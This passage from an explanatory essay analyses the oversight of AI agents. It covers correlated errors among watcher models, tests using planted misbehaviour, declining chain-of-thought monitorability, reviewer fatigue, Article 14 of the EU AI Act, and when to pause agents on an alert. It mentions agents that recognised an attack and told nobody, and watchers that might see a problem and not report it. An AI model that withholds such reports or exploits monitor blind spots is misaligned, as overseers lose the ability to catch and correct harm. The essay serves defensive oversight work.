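independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent.

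Models' forecasts overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models' predictions on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Choosing watchers from different companies helps, but maybe not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it accepted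 mistakes it would have made too. A watcher could similarly miss a problem with an action it would have taken itself.

How overseers combine the watchers' verdicts also matters. On a test of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote discards correct answers that only a few models give. An overseer can use more of these answers by investigating whenever even one watcher objects, though this causes more false alarms. If three independent watchers each flag 1 per cent of harmless actions, together they flag about 3 per cent.

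All these measurements come from questions with known answers, and none tested whether models notice misbehaviour by other agents. They also cover only honest mistakes, but a watcher might notice a problem and not report it, like the agents in July that recognised the attack as outside their task and told nobody. Using a different family of models for the watchers, as Anderson recommends, probably reduces this failure to report more than it reduces shared mistakes.

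Watchers of different kinds are likely to be more independent of one another than watchers that use different language models. For example, a program that only counts network connections doesn't read an agent's explanation, so it can't misinterpret it. OpenAI's technical report calls for several overlapping, independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once.

People can also test a watcher without matching its speed. They can plant known examples of misbehaviour in the agents' records and count how many the watcher reports. If it catches all of 300 randomly chosen planted cases, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of cases like these. The test gives little evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant.

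Such tests also need repeating as models change. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, and much of OpenAI's own plan relies on that reasoning.

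### How oversight wears down the overseer

Even a good watcher can leave people with tedious work. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A watcher catches nine of the ten but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless actions. Staff then receive about 1,009 alerts a day, fewer than 1 per cent of them real. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 84 hours, a full day's work for 11 people.

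A reviewer who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row is poorly prepared for a real one. If tired reviewers dismiss a third of the real alerts, the company stops six of the ten dangerous actions instead of nine. Reviewers can also trust the watcher too much. Those with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, may take a lack of alerts as proof that all is well.

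In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about the current situation, so they are least ready to step in when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests.

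They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. These summaries make users even less attentive, although no developer intended this.

Mitchell and colleagues argue a position, and some of their evidence about AI is preliminary or self-reported by users. People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already running. Decades of research on automation make the decline they describe plausible, but its size among people who oversee AI agents is still unclear.

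Their remedies include breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and regular practice without AI. Planted errors can test reviewers as well as watchers. If a company adds 20 planted cases to the 1,009 alerts and a reviewer misses half of the planted cases assigned to them, the reviewer needs a break or more training. Reviewers can also record their judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that it does not sway them.

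Some of these remedies slow each review. Asking for a written judgement on all 1,009 alerts would add hours of work and delay the response to the real ones. Written judgements make more sense for a few irreversible decisions, ideally with the agent paused while the reviewer thinks.

### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, their own tendency to rely too much on the system.

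For some systems that identify people remotely, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of false matches get past both. But if both reviewers defer to the AI's suggestion, the second check adds little.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed both dates, partly because technical standards were late. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. An agent that buys aluminium tubing would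 probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 sets no maximum delay, though a stop button that nobody could press in time would hardly be effective oversight. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, notes that Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement does not make clear whether an overseer may press the button without asking a manager first.

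### Whether to stop before knowing

When an alert comes in, staff can pause the agents while they investigate or let them continue. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, h the damage per hour if it is real and the agents continue, and c the cost per hour of pausing them for a false alarm. Pausing first is better if

p × h > (1 − p) × c.

The length of the investigation does not appear in this condition because both losses grow in proportion to it. If the damage accelerates, a longer investigation strengthens the case for pausing.

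Suppose a needless pause costs a company $10,000 an hour and a real incident costs $200,000 an hour. The company should pause its agents before checking an alert if the chance that the alert is real is above 4.8 per cent. In the earlier example, only 9 of 1,009 alerts were real, or 0.9 per cent, so staff should let the agents continue while they check. If staff clear 950 of the false alarms within half an hour, 9 of the remaining 59 alerts are real, or 15 per cent, so they should then pause the agents. This supports a rule like OpenAI's, which gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a real problem.

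Half an hour is too long if a real incident would cost more. At $10 million an hour, pausing at once is better whenever the chance of a real incident is above 0.1 per cent. Pausing at once is also better when the pause itself costs little. If staff can pause just the agent that triggered the alert, at a cost of $100 an hour, they should do so immediately even if a real incident would cost only $200,000 an hour.

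A company that considers only its own losses will pause too rarely. If it bears a tenth of the $200,000 and outsiders bear the rest, it has reason to pause only when the chance is above 33 per cent, so it would not pause for any of the 59 remaining alerts. In July, much of the damage fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Making developers liable for harm to others would bring their threshold for pausing closer to the right one.

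Reducing false alarms too much can also make a monitor miss real problems. AISI revised one of its cheating monitors several times to reduce false alarms, and it treats the number of cases it found as a minimum because the monitor may still have missed some. By the same formula, a missed hour of a $200,000 incident costs as much as 20 hours of needless pauses.

Staff can act on this comparison only if they are allowed to stop the agents themselves. If an engineer has to wait 40 minutes for a manager's permission, a disturbance that doubles every ten minutes grows to 16 times its original size. The company could let any trained responder stop the agents but require a manager's approval to restart them, since the harm from a needless pause is usually easier to undo than the harm from a late one.

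Formal authority to pause AI agents may not be enough if a needless pause damages an engineer's career and a late one does not. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping productivity targets that discourage careful review, and choosing overseers who do not benefit from approving the agents' work. OpenAI lets staff paged about the most severe alerts end the experiments involved. It has also promised a protocol to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.
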